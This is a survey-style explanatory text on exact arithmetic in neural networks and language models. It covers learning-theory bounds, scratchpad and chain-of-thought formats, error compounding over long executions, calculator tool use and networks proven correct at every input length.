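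György and colleagues studied the task of deciding whether one binary number is at least as large as another. They chose a small set of examples from which gradient training was certain to reach the exact rule eventually, but in simulations it got there very slowly. They also cite an experiment in which a transformer started with parameters that solved a logic task exactly, then lost that solution during ordinary training on correct examples. The usual loss keeps falling as the model grows more confident, even when every answer is already right, so training can move the parameters towards a different rule that fits the training examples with a wider margin.

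### The case against statistical training

György and colleagues argue that these difficulties come from using statistical learning for deduction, where it is the wrong paradigm. Statistical learning lowers the average error quickly. For simple linear rules, the error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of examples, whatever the distribution of inputs. But finding the exact rule can take far more examples.

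Suppose a learner has to decide whether a ≥ b for random m-bit numbers. The rule a > b gives the same answer unless the numbers are equal, which happens with probability 2^-m. For m = 50, a learner would need hundreds of trillions of random pairs to have a good chance of seeing a tie. Without a tie in its data, no learner can tell which of the two rules produced them.

A learner might still favour the right rule by luck or design, so György and colleagues also prove a bound for symmetric learners. These have no built-in preference between certain versions of a problem. If we transform the training data, for example by swapping the labels "yes" and "no", the learned rule changes in the same way. Let h be the correct rule and gh its version under a transformation g. If a symmetric learner has fewer than

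1 / (2 × the smallest probability, over all g, that h and gh disagree)

examples, it fails to learn h with probability at least 1/4. (The distribution of inputs has to be symmetric too.) Swapping the two numbers and also swapping the labels turns a ≥ b into a > b. A learner with both symmetries therefore has no reason to prefer either rule until it sees a tie, and the bound is 2^(m−1) examples. This applies to standard MLPs, and György and colleagues state that a similar result holds for transformers.

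The bound applies to a specific rule, but only when the training data is random. A single tie in the training set would rule out a > b. György and colleagues prove that for any linear rule on d bits, some set of at most 2d + 2 examples teaches it exactly to a learner that chooses the widest margin. For two 50-bit numbers, that is 202 examples. They doubt that a neural network could learn from so few, but the contrast with random data shows how much the choice of examples matters. It also mattered for addition, when Zhou and colleagues balanced the lengths of the carry chains.

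Critics could object that statistical methods are working and may eventually become exact if developers add data wherever models fail. György and colleagues accept that this could happen, but reply that even unlikely mistakes matter when the outcome could be catastrophic, and that a clear goal would speed up progress. Their argument therefore supports changing what developers aim for more strongly than it shows that current methods can't succeed.

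Another objection is that symbolic software can do the deduction, with a learned model only guiding the search or translating problems into formal language. They agree that such a system can guarantee correct answers when the problem is already in symbolic form. But if a model has to translate the problem from ordinary language, the translation must also be flawless. They cite a 2025 system that translated 76% of problems correctly when they resembled its training data and 46% when they didn't.

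Verifying that a network is exact is also very hard. Even when the task is only to compare two m-bit numbers, testing every input takes 2^(2m) trials. György and colleagues suggest formal verification and a better understanding of networks' internal mechanisms as alternatives. They argue that exactness is a useful goal even where nobody can yet confirm that a network has reached it.

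## Working through the steps in writing

A transformer that answers in a single pass has to finish the calculation within a fixed number of layers, however long the numbers are. If it writes out intermediate steps first, each token adds another pass through all the layers, and later passes can read the results already written. The steps may follow a fixed format that the model was trained on, called a scratchpad, or be free text, called a chain of thought.

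### What written steps add in theory

Theorists measure what a transformer can compute in a single pass by comparing it with circuits. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the length of the input. Each gate can check whether at least a set number of its inputs are on. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer without written steps, calculating with realistic precision, can solve only problems in TC⁰. They later proved that transformers that write a polynomial number of steps, such as n² for an input of n symbols, can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

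In 2023 Guhao Feng and colleagues proved that a transformer of fixed size can evaluate nested arithmetic expressions modulo a prime by writing out the steps. They also proved that, under a standard assumption about circuits, a network with a fixed number of layers would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the expression to give the answer directly.

Adding or multiplying two whole numbers is within TC⁰, so these theorems don't show that sums and products need written steps. The two-layer network of Bai and colleagues multiplied four-digit numbers without writing any steps. For ordinary arithmetic, written steps probably help mainly by making the rule easier to learn, because each step is a small calculation with a known right answer.

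### A scratchpad for one sum

Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, designed a scratchpad modelled on a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and rewrites one symbol at a time on a tape. Each line is a copy of the previous line with a few small changes. This is the scratchpad for 147 + 255:

| Text written | Calculation |
|---|---|
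| 147+255 | The problem |
| 14h+25f(1,2) | 7 + 5 = 12, so write 2 and carry 1 |
| 1e+2f(1,02) | 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, so write 0 and carry 1 |
| b+c(0,402) | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so write 4 and carry 0 |
| 402 | The answer |

The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the column being added. The brackets contain the carry and the answer so far. By the last line the network only has to copy 402, so it can write the leading digit first without looking ahead for carries.

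Maxwell Nye and colleagues introduced scratchpads for language models in 2021. According to Hou and colleagues, the models in that work performed strongly on problems like those in training but generalized only modestly to longer arithmetic problems, and several later studies found no significant improvement on longer problems.

Their own format did better. They trained a transformer with 150 million parameters on sums of up to 50 digits, and it got 98% of 100-digit sums right. Similar networks got 97% right when multiplying 100-digit numbers by one- or three-digit numbers. They also restricted some attention heads to the last few tokens, a position method that earlier work had found helpful for copying. Accuracy on long sums still varied considerably across five random seeds.

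The working for two 100-digit numbers takes more than 15,000 characters, so an accuracy of 98% means about one wrong answer for every 800,000 characters written. Doubling the number of digits roughly quadruples the length of the working.

### Barriers to longer chains

Merrill and Sabharwal's result concerns what a transformer can represent. Kraus and colleagues asked whether a transformer trained on short chains of thought would stay correct on longer ones. They proved that if C-RASP, the language of counting programs, can describe every step of a chain, then the problem the chain solves is already in TC⁰. With a fixed vocabulary and standard position methods, the extra power of written steps is therefore not expected to extend to lengths beyond those seen in training.

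One obstacle is copying. A network can copy a text by finding where the last few symbols occurred earlier and writing what came next, but this fails if the same run of symbols occurs in several places. Hou and colleagues' proof for their scratchpads does not cover text with such repetition. Their training and test problems used random digits, which rarely contain long repeated runs like those in 777,777 + 555,555.

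The other obstacle is finding the latest value of something that has changed several times. If a chain sets x to 0 and then to 1, x ends up as 1, and reversing the order makes it 0. Counting the 0s and 1s can't distinguish the two cases because the counts are the same. C-RASP has the same difficulty with carries when it reads the columns starting from the units.

Kraus and colleagues overcome the two obstacles with two changes to the format:

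- **Signposts:** every position gets its own label, so the network can find it directly. Index hints are an example.
- **Value changes:** the chain records each change along with the old value, such as 0→1. If x starts at 0 and the log contains two changes from 0 to 1 and one from 1 to 0, x must be 1. The order of the entries no longer matters, so counting is enough.

They prove that an idealized learner with an unlimited supply of signposts can learn to imitate any Turing machine at every length. The chain's length grows only in proportion to the machine's running time plus the length of the input. Real vocabularies are finite, but a finite set of signposts would be enough in practice because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once.

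The format matters a lot for parity. For 1101, one suitable chain is "even, odd, even, odd". The network alternates the two words until it has written one more word than there are 1s, and the last word is the answer. This only requires comparing two counts, which C-RASP can do. Transformers trained on strings of up to 30 symbols did well at 60 symbols with this kind of format but failed with a more obvious chain. On the harder task of tracking the order of five objects through a series of rearrangements, combining signposts and value changes worked best. These results come from the three best random seeds, chosen partly by their accuracy on longer problems, so typical runs may do worse.

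### The compounding argument

Even a model that has learned the right steps has many chances to make an error in a long chain. The formula for independent close carries, (1 − p)^n, applies here too, with p the chance of an error at each step and n the number of steps. With p = 0.001, a chain of 100 steps succeeds 90.5% of the time, but a chain of 10,000 steps succeeds 0.0045% of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that the same formula also gives reason for optimism, because a small gain in accuracy per step can make a much longer chain possible. If a model errs with probability p at each step, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is ln(s) / ln(1 − p).

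| Chance of error per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 10,000 steps | Steps completed with 50% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | practically 0 | 69 |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 0.0045% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 37% | 6,931 |

The argument assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that the model never repairs them. The last assumption is the easiest to challenge, because a model that writes out its working can check it. If the model repairs 90% of its errors before they affect the answer, an error rate of 0.1% per step becomes an effective rate of 0.01%, and success over 10,000 steps rises from 0.0045% to 37%. Accuracy still falls towards zero as the chain grows, so a strictly exact system has to repair every error or make none.

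### Running totals over many steps

Sinha and colleagues tested these assumptions with a task that requires no planning. They gave models a dictionary of common words, each with a number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total.

Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when answering without written reasoning, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, even though the researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, whether or not that total was right.

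To find out why, they replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made at turn 100. Errors in this setting are therefore not independent, although the carry errors Bie and colleagues studied within single sums often appeared to be. Larger models did better with a long, correct history, but a history full of errors still affected them.

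Written reasoning removed this effect. When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that training these models to get answers right, rather than only to continue text, may make them less likely to repeat a pattern of errors. The models also worked without their reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped.

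Reasoning also allowed models to add far more numbers in one turn. Even very large models couldn't reliably add more than six without it, but GPT-5 could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy when it reasoned, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one uncorrected error per 10,000 steps. These models are from 2025. GPT-6.1 Sol solved sums of 1,000 digits in October 2026, which suggests that long executions have since become more reliable.

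### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A similar question about long executions caused a public argument in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. In one of these, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.

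The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero from about eight disks (255 moves). They also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles neared that size, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models were fundamentally limited in carrying out exact procedures.

Where the first error occurs is hard to reconcile with a constant error rate per move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but made an error before move 50 with twelve. If the chance of error were the same on every move, the first error would tend to come at about the same point in both puzzles.

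Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply largely written by Claude Opus, made three main objections:

- **Output length:** models sometimes stopped deliberately, with remarks about not making the answer too long, and the automatic grading counted this as failure.
- **Impossible puzzles:** another of the puzzles, River Crossing, has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, but the study included such cases.
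- **Programs:** when asked for a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models succeeded with very high accuracy, although Lawsen ran only a few trials.

The second objection is clearly right, but it doesn't explain every failure in River Crossing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. The first objection is weaker. Lawsen estimates about ten tokens per move, so the answer for eight disks needs around 2,600 tokens, and a limit of 64,000 is enough for twelve disks. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before this limit and attributes it to models stopping early. The programs show that the models could write the algorithm, but not that they could carry out hundreds of moves themselves.

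Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both sides' explanations with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time to keep each answer short, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Output length therefore can't be the whole explanation. On solvable versions of River Crossing, the model succeeded with up to 100 pairs. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

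### Voting on every step

Later work got past the collapse at eight disks. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used language models to complete more than a million steps of the Tower of Hanoi, enough for 20 disks, without a mistake. They made a separate request for every move, containing only the information needed for that move. For each move, they collected answers until one led every other by a set number of votes, and they discarded answers with warning signs such as incorrect formatting.

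If a single vote is right with probability q, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote chooses correctly with probability:

1 / (1 + ((1 − q) / q)^k)

If each step is correct with probability q = 0.99, a chain of a million unchecked steps has practically no chance of success. Requiring the chosen answer at each step to lead by three votes raises the chance to about 34%, and requiring a lead of four raises it to 99%. Relatively small models without special reasoning training were good enough.

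The formula works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one at every step. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that this condition fails in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places. o4-mini and GPT-5.2 made almost no errors on most moves but were wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones. If q is 0.4, requiring a three-vote lead selects the right move only 23% of the time, and requiring a larger lead lowers that percentage. The hard moves also differed between models, so the difficulty seems to come more from what each model has learned than from the puzzle itself.

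Pushkin and Abbé improved results by having the model continue for eight moves whenever its votes disagreed, because a wrong move can lead to contradictions that are easier to notice. With this method, o4-mini could solve puzzles with 13 pieces on each side, which take 195 moves, but it failed beyond 11 pieces when it handled each move in isolation. A model that can help complete a million easy steps may therefore still fail within 200 if a few are hard for it, which seriously weakens any argument based on one average error rate.

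### Planted errors

Researchers can directly measure how well a model repairs errors by planting one in the working. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the first part of a solution to a school word problem and asked them to finish it. In one version, an equation had the wrong result. The table shows accuracy on 100 problems for seven of the models.

| Model | Correct working | Working with a wrong equation |
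|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |
| Average of all 13 | 96% | 78% |

In one problem, the planted error was 42 + 14 = 54. GPT-4o mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In another, the working contained 40 − 7 = 89. Gemini 3 Flash called this a typo, recalculated it and got the right answer. Mistral Large also recalculated but did not identify the wrong step.

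The strongest models can evidently repair many errors of this kind, but the test is probably easier than finding an error that arises naturally. An equation like 40 − 7 = 89 is obviously wrong, while a missed carry in a long sum may leave an answer that looks plausible. The problems were also short enough for a model to start over.

The effect of an error in a model's working depends heavily on the difficulty of the problem. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took only problems that a model had solved, changed one step in its working, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. On school word problems, Gemma 2 9B continued as if the error weren't there 94.5% of the time, and only 3.9% of its answers became wrong. On harder arithmetic with several steps, 64.5% of the numerical errors led to a wrong answer.

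A likely explanation is that the model can solve the easy problems without relying on the altered step, but needs what it has written down to solve the harder ones. This supports the idea that written steps store intermediate results, but it also means that errors in those steps do the most damage on the harder problems, where the steps are most useful.

Planted errors had very different effects on school word problems in the two studies. Llama 3.1 8B lost 35 percentage points in the first, while Gemma 2 9B was barely affected in the second. The studies used different models and different kinds of error. Aravindan and Kejriwal always gave an equation a false result, in a solution that the model hadn't written, whereas Jia and Mu changed a number or an operation in the model's own working. How often models recover from an error therefore depends heavily on the set-up. Training may matter too,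 since a small DeepSeek model trained for reasoning carried fewer errors through to its answers than the other two models Jia and Mu tested.

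## Passing the calculation to a tool

A model that writes out a long sum step by step has to get every step right. It can avoid most of this work by writing a short program or calculator expression for ordinary software to run. Python adds and multiplies whole numbers exactly at any length that fits in the computer's memory, so the calculation can be exact in the strict sense. But the model can still make mistakes in deciding what to calculate or in reporting the result.

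### From a word problem to an answer

Suppose a factory packs 4,827 boxes of 36 screws, then finds that 1,958 of the screws are faulty. It has 4,827 × 36 − 1,958 = 171,814 good screws. The table shows the steps of a tool call, with a made-up error at each step.

| Step | Example of an error | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the problem needs a calculation | The model answers directly and gets a digit wrong | 171,714 |
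| Turn the problem into an expression | It subtracts the faulty screws from the boxes: (4827 − 1958) × 36 | 103,284 |
| Copy the numbers | It writes 4872 instead of 4827 | 173,434 |
| Run the calculation | The software keeps only four significant digits | 171,800 |
| Copy the result back | The model swaps the last two digits | 171,841 |
| Use the result | It subtracts the faulty screws a second time | 169,856 |

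Running the calculation is usually the safest step, but its accuracy depends on the software. For example, JavaScript's ordinary numbers hold only about 16 significant digits, which made the answer key in *LLM Mental Math* wrong.

### Calculation, transcription and plan

Mohsenvand proves a theorem about answers that combine the results of several calls. A wrong answer requires at least one of three failures:

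- a wrong calculation, where a call doesn't return the intended result even for the right input
- a wrong transcription, where a call receives the wrong input, either from the problem or from an earlier result
- a wrong plan for combining the results, which would give a wrong answer even if every result were right

The proof follows the calls in order. If the first call receives the right input and calculates correctly, its result is right, so the next call has a correct result to work from, and so on. Once all the results are right, only the way the model combines them can make the answer wrong. It follows that:

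P(wrong answer) ≤ P(wrong calculation) + P(wrong transcription) + P(wrong plan)

An exact tool removes only errors in the calculation. If the transcription is wrong in 2% of problems and the plan in 5%, up to 7% of the answers can still be wrong, whether or not the two kinds of error are related.

Adding the faulty screws instead of subtracting them would formally count as a wrong calculation, because the call wouldn't return the intended result. But no calculator could prevent this, so in practice it is a planning error. The theorem also assumes that the model makes every call. If it does some arithmetic itself, calculation errors become possible again.

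Mohsenvand trained a small model to pass calculations to exact procedures that run on a rendered sheet. On new phrasings, the model wrote the correct computation for 98.3% of expressions in ordinary text, 96.7% of equations and 92.8% of word problems. It made more errors on problems that required more interpretation.

### How much an exact tool helps

Bie and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro sums that needed almost no planning. Even with code execution, the model made errors when it didn't use the tool or miscopied the tool's answer. A model that miscopied one digit in 10,000 would get about 1% of 100-digit results wrong. Software can reduce copying errors by putting the tool's output directly into the reply, as Mohsenvand's system does.

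Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, tested seven models without a calculator, with one they had to use, and with one they could choose to use. The three problem sets were products of two to seven numbers with up to four digits each, squares of numbers with 4 to 40 digits, and school word problems with the original small numbers replaced by large ones. The table shows accuracy for five of the models, first without the calculator and then when they had to use it.

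| Model | Products | Squares | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% → 100% | 81% → 100% | 72% → 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 90% → 100% | 11% → 100% | 66% → 64% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 42% → 100% | 1% → 100% | 59% → 55% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 31% → 29% | 0% → 66% | 52% → 28% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 18% → 2% |

For the first three models, the calculator removed nearly all errors in pure multiplication but made little difference to word problems. We would expect this if most of their errors on word problems came from the plan or the transcription. Some of those errors may have other causes. Wu and colleagues limited replies to 512 tokens, which could have cut some reasoning short, and replacing small numbers with large ones can make a sensible problem strange.

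The calculator made Llama 3.2 3B worse. On word problems, it corrected 10 of the model's wrong answers but made 219 right answers wrong. Since the calculator worked for other models, Llama must have had trouble writing the calls to it or using the results.

### Everyday calculations

*The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, October 2025) tested five chatbots on 500 everyday calculations in subjects such as finance, health, physics and statistics. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 63% right, followed by Grok 4 (62.8%), DeepSeek V3.2 (52.0%), ChatGPT-5 (49.4%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (45.2%). Most of the researchers work for Omni Calculator, whose online calculators supplied the correct answers, so the company has an interest in the result.

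The researchers used the chatbots' official interfaces and don't report whether the models could run code, so the scores don't cleanly measure arithmetic either with or without tools. Some errors suggest that the models didn't run code. For example, $50,000 at 5% interest, compounded weekly, grows to $53,892.27 in 18 months. ChatGPT-5 answered $53,908.65 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered $53,906.50, although a single line of code would have given the right amount.

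Herambourg and colleagues classified 34.7% of the errors as rounding or precision errors and 33.4% as calculation errors. Wrong formulas made up 13.4%, wrong assumptions 11.8% and wrong input values 4.7%. If a tool had prevented every rounding and calculation error, the average score would have risen from about 54% to about 85%.

That is probably too optimistic, because a model that uses a calculator still has to round the result correctly. The grading required answers to match Omni's calculator exactly, to the number of digits it displays. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly calculated a body mass index of 31.874 but reported it as 31.8 instead of 31.9, a mistake it could also have made after using a tool.

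The line between calculation and planning errors is also less clear than these percentages suggest. In one question, a 35-year-old has $40,000 saved, adds $500 every month and earns a 7% return compounded annually, and the task is to calculate the balance at 67. The expected answer is $1,009,919.76, and Grok 4 gave $1,056,211.38. Herambourg and colleagues attribute the error to a slip in calculating 40,000 × 1.07^32, but the slip they describe amounts to less than $50. Grok's answer is correct to the cent if each year's $6,000 is added at the start of the year, while the expected answer is correct if it is added at the end. The two answers therefore most likely differ because of this assumption, and the question doesn't specify which one to use.

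Other errors have nothing to do with arithmetic. Asked for the area of a six-pointed star with 5 cm sides, DeepSeek answered 21.65 cm² instead of 129.9 cm². It evaluated its formula correctly, but the formula was wrong.

### When models choose to call a tool

Some simple calculations are easy to overlook because nothing in the text marks them as arithmetic problems. GitHub Next's *GPT-4 with Calc*, an early project that had GPT-4 write code for Python to run, gives the example of a text that wrongly says a company whose figure rose 2% had a larger relative increase than one whose figure rose 28%.

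Models also misjudge whether to use a calculator on problems that are plainly arithmetic. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 4,000 arithmetic problems. They counted a model as needing the calculator for a problem if it failed at least one of ten attempts without the calculator. They then made the calculator available and recorded whether the model used it. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

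| Model | Problems that needed the calculator | Called when needed | Called when not needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 578 | 76% | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B | 834 | 30% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,623 | 26% | 14% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,085 | 25% | 31% |

Three of the four models skipped the calculator in most of the cases where they needed it, and Llama 3.2 3B used it more often when it didn't need it than when it did. This standard of need is strict, since a model that succeeds nine times out of ten still counts as needing help, but it is reasonable for arithmetic, where a reliable alternative is available.

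Stronger models seem to miss fewer of these calls. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 chose to use the calculator for every large square and for 66% of the smaller products, although it could solve 99% of the smaller products alone. Needless calls mainly waste time and money. More seriously, Mistral Small 3.1 didn't call the calculator for 305 of the 656 squares that the calculator would have helped it solve, so its accuracy was 35% when it could choose and 66% when it had to call.

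Telling models to be more selective about calling tools doesn't work reliably. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, tested six models on tasks that included arithmetic, factual questions and tracing the steps of a program. When they told Qwen3-4B to use tools sparingly, it also made fewer calls on hard tasks, where each skipped call reduced accuracy about 2.5 times as much as on easy ones. The same instruction barely affected Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on hard tasks. But when they asked that model to reason first about whether it needed a tool, its overall accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%, because it described calls without making them.

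Both groups found that a simple classifier could use a model's internal activity to predict, before the model began to answer, whether it would need a tool. Cheng and colleagues used this prediction to force or block tool calls. On new arithmetic problems, the share of wrong decisions about whether to use a tool fell from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 14.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

They describe this as a gap between knowing and doing, but the evidence for "knowing" is fairly weak, because a classifier can detect information that the model never uses. In arithmetic, the length of the numbers and the number of operations indicate how hard a problem is, so a rule based on these alone might do nearly as well. The practical result is more convincing than the interpretation, since the classifier clearly improved the decisions.

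Training can also teach a model when to call a tool. Mohsenvand's trained model made 98.9% of the calls it should have made, compared with 80.9% for the original model with four examples in its prompt. It also made very few unnecessary calls. But it got 49.1% of 1,069 new school word problems right, while the original model got 54.9%. It did worse both on problems where it used the exact procedures and on those it answered directly, so the training had probably weakened its reasoning.

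### External and built-in calculators

Researchers developed two main ways of connecting models to external tools. In program-aided prompting, the model writes its solution as a program and an interpreter runs it. Toolformer, from 2023, learned to insert calls to a calculator and other tools into its text. In *Calc-X and Calcformers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues assembled more than 300,000 problems to teach models to use a calculator while reasoning. Current systems with code execution combine the two approaches by letting the model decide when to write and run a program.

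Another option is to build the calculator into the network. *OccamLLM* (Dugan, Jiménez-Benetó and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model's internal activity to control a symbolic calculator, which produces the result in a single step. It got 100% of single operations right and outperformed GPT-4o both with and without a code interpreter. *IGC* (2025) gives a Llama model a module that imitates a calculator and runs on the same graphics processor. It also takes a single step, without writing intermediate tokens, and outperformed models almost 100 times larger on an arithmetic benchmark.

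A built-in calculator is faster than code because the model doesn't have to write a program and wait for its output. Dugan and colleagues also consider it more secure, since running model-written code can be dangerous, while a calculator performs only a fixed set of operations. But code is more flexible, because one program can contain hundreds of operations, along with loops and conditions. Its author can also test it on other inputs.

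Both designs still allow transcription and planning errors. A built-in calculator doesn't need a written expression, but the network still has to pass it the right numbers and choose the right operation. Perfect accuracy on single operations is weak evidence of accuracy on word problems, where choosing the operations is often the difficult part. These errors are easier to find in written code because a user can compare an expression such as 4827*36-1958 with the question and notice a swapped digit or a misplaced bracket. A built-in calculator would have to record its inputs and operations to allow the same check.

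## Networks proved to be exact

Ordinary software adds numbers of any length exactly, by repeating a few small steps that a programmer can check. Some networks work in much the same way, and researchers have proved that a few of them, or small machines extracted from them, are correct for inputs of any length.

Suppose a network adds two numbers written on a sheet outside it. At each step it reads the two digits in one column, writes a digit of the answer and passes on a carry, and it has no other memory. The numbers can be as long as we like, but a step has only 200 possible inputs. If the network handles all 200 correctly, it gets the first column right and passes on the right carry, so it gets the second column right too, and so on to the end. (A real system also needs cases for the blank cells beyond the end of a number.)

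The same argument works whenever each step reads a bounded piece of external memory and passes on only one of a finite number of states, because checking a finite number of cases then settles what happens at every length. Mohsenvand traces the idea to Edward Moore's 1956 work on finite machines. For the same reason, checking a few thousand neighbourhoods would settle whether Wei's multiplication network is exact. A transformer that rereads its whole text at every step doesn't meet the condition, because the text can keep growing.

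### Programs that call themselves

Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, gave what they believed was the first proof of this kind for a network that had learned a program. They used a Neural Programmer-Interpreter, a design Scott Reed and Nando de Freitas introduced in 2015. To add, it works on a grid with four rows, for the two numbers, the carries and the answer, and reads one cell per row. It calls named subprograms, such as one that adds a column and one that shifts its position one column to the left. A hidden state vector carries information from step to step.

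In the original version, the main program loops over these two subprograms until it runs out of columns. The hidden state lasts through the whole loop, so it could come to depend on the number of columns. Cai and colleagues changed the training examples so that the program adds one column and then calls itself. Each call resets the hidden state to zero, so information passes from one column to the next only through the grid, and each call takes a small, fixed number of steps. They listed every sequence of inputs that could occur within a call, constructed addition problems that produce all of them, and confirmed that the network acted correctly on every one.

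After training on 200 examples with numbers of up to three digits, both versions added numbers of up to 5,000 digits without an error, so these tests couldn't distinguish the version with a proof from the one without. But after training on only five one-digit sums, the recursive version could solve long sums built from the same digit pairs, while the looping version failed. When trained to sort lists of at most two numbers, the looping version correctly sorted 6.7% of three-number lists, while the recursive version sorted every list in the tests, up to 90 numbers long.

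The guarantee depends on the list of cases being complete and on the software that moves around the grid. Cai and colleagues also point out that their method would fail for inputs like handwritten digits, which vary in too many ways to list.

### Proving that training finds the rule

Cai and colleagues checked a network after training it, whereas *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) proves in advance that gradient training will succeed. The proof covers two-layer networks of infinite width, an idealized case in which a formula gives the result of training.

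The method splits binary addition into local rules for adding the two bits in a column and for moving a carry to the left. Each training example, or template, shows one local situation and leaves everything else blank. Forty templates are enough for 10-bit addition, which has more than a million possible pairs of inputs. To add, the network applies the rules repeatedly, and rounding after each step removes small errors.

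For a new input, the average output of the trained networks is a weighted sum of the answers in the templates. Templates that match part of the input get a positive weight, and the others get a weight that is zero or slightly negative. An output bit is correct if the positive weight exceeds the interference from the templates that don't match. For addition, a bit is always correct with fewer than four interfering templates, and no bit has more than one. Individual networks vary randomly around this average, so the method averages many of them. The number of networks needed grows with the square of the number of bits.

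This guarantee is weaker than strict exactness because it holds with high probability, and only for numbers up to a fixed length. Longer numbers require retraining. The researchers trained real networks only to rearrange bits, and evaluated the formula for addition and multiplication. Still, theirs is the only proof here that training will find the right rule, and it relies on making the templates very informative.

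### A controller on a grid

Papazov and colleagues gave their networks less information about the algorithm. Their controller moves over an unlimited grid, one cell at a time. At each step it reads the symbol x_t in its cell, updates a hidden vector h and produces scores for what to write and where to move:

- new hidden vector: h_t = A[x_t] h_{t−1}
- scores for the symbol to write: B[x_t] h_{t−1}
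- scores for the move (left, right, up, down or stop): C[x_t] h_{t−1}

A, B and C each contain one matrix per symbol, and the controller takes the action with the highest score. If h has a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else, it represents one state of a finite machine, and multiplying it by A[x_t] can move the 1 to another place. A controller with 11 dimensions can therefore reproduce any machine with 11 states. The researchers' hand-written program, or "expert", for binary addition has 11 states.

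The expert erases the last digit of the second number, takes it along the row below to a marker under the matching column of the first number, and adds it there. It passes any carry to the left, moves the marker one column and fetches the next digit. The controller trains on traces of this process, which record each symbol read, each symbol written and each move. The traces don't record the expert's internal state, so the controller has to learn to remember the digit while it moves.

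| Task | Training traces | Digits in training (at most) | Digits in the longest tests | Training schedules that passed, of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 | 5,000 | 5 |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 | 5,000 | 5 |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 | 1,000 | 3 |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 | 1,000 | 2 |

To pass, a controller had to match every one of the expert's actions on ten random problems and on every combination of numbers made of one repeated digit. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made of 9s takes about 50 million actions. All nine binary-addition controllers passed the random tests at 5,000 digits, but four failed on repeated digits. Repeated-digit problems are harder here than in ordinary column addition because the expert adds the second number one digit at a time. In binary 1111 + 1111, adding the first 1 turns 1111 into 10000, so a carry crosses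 the whole number.

Two standard recurrent networks also passed on both binary tasks, so the results don't depend on this particular update rule.

### Gold's theorem

Papazov and colleagues chose traces over plain problems and answers partly because of a 1967 theorem by E. Mark Gold. In Gold's setting, a learner sees examples one after another and guesses a rule after each. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) defines identifying the rule in the limit as guessing correctly from some point onwards. Gold proved that no algorithm can do this for every computable function if it sees only inputs and outputs.

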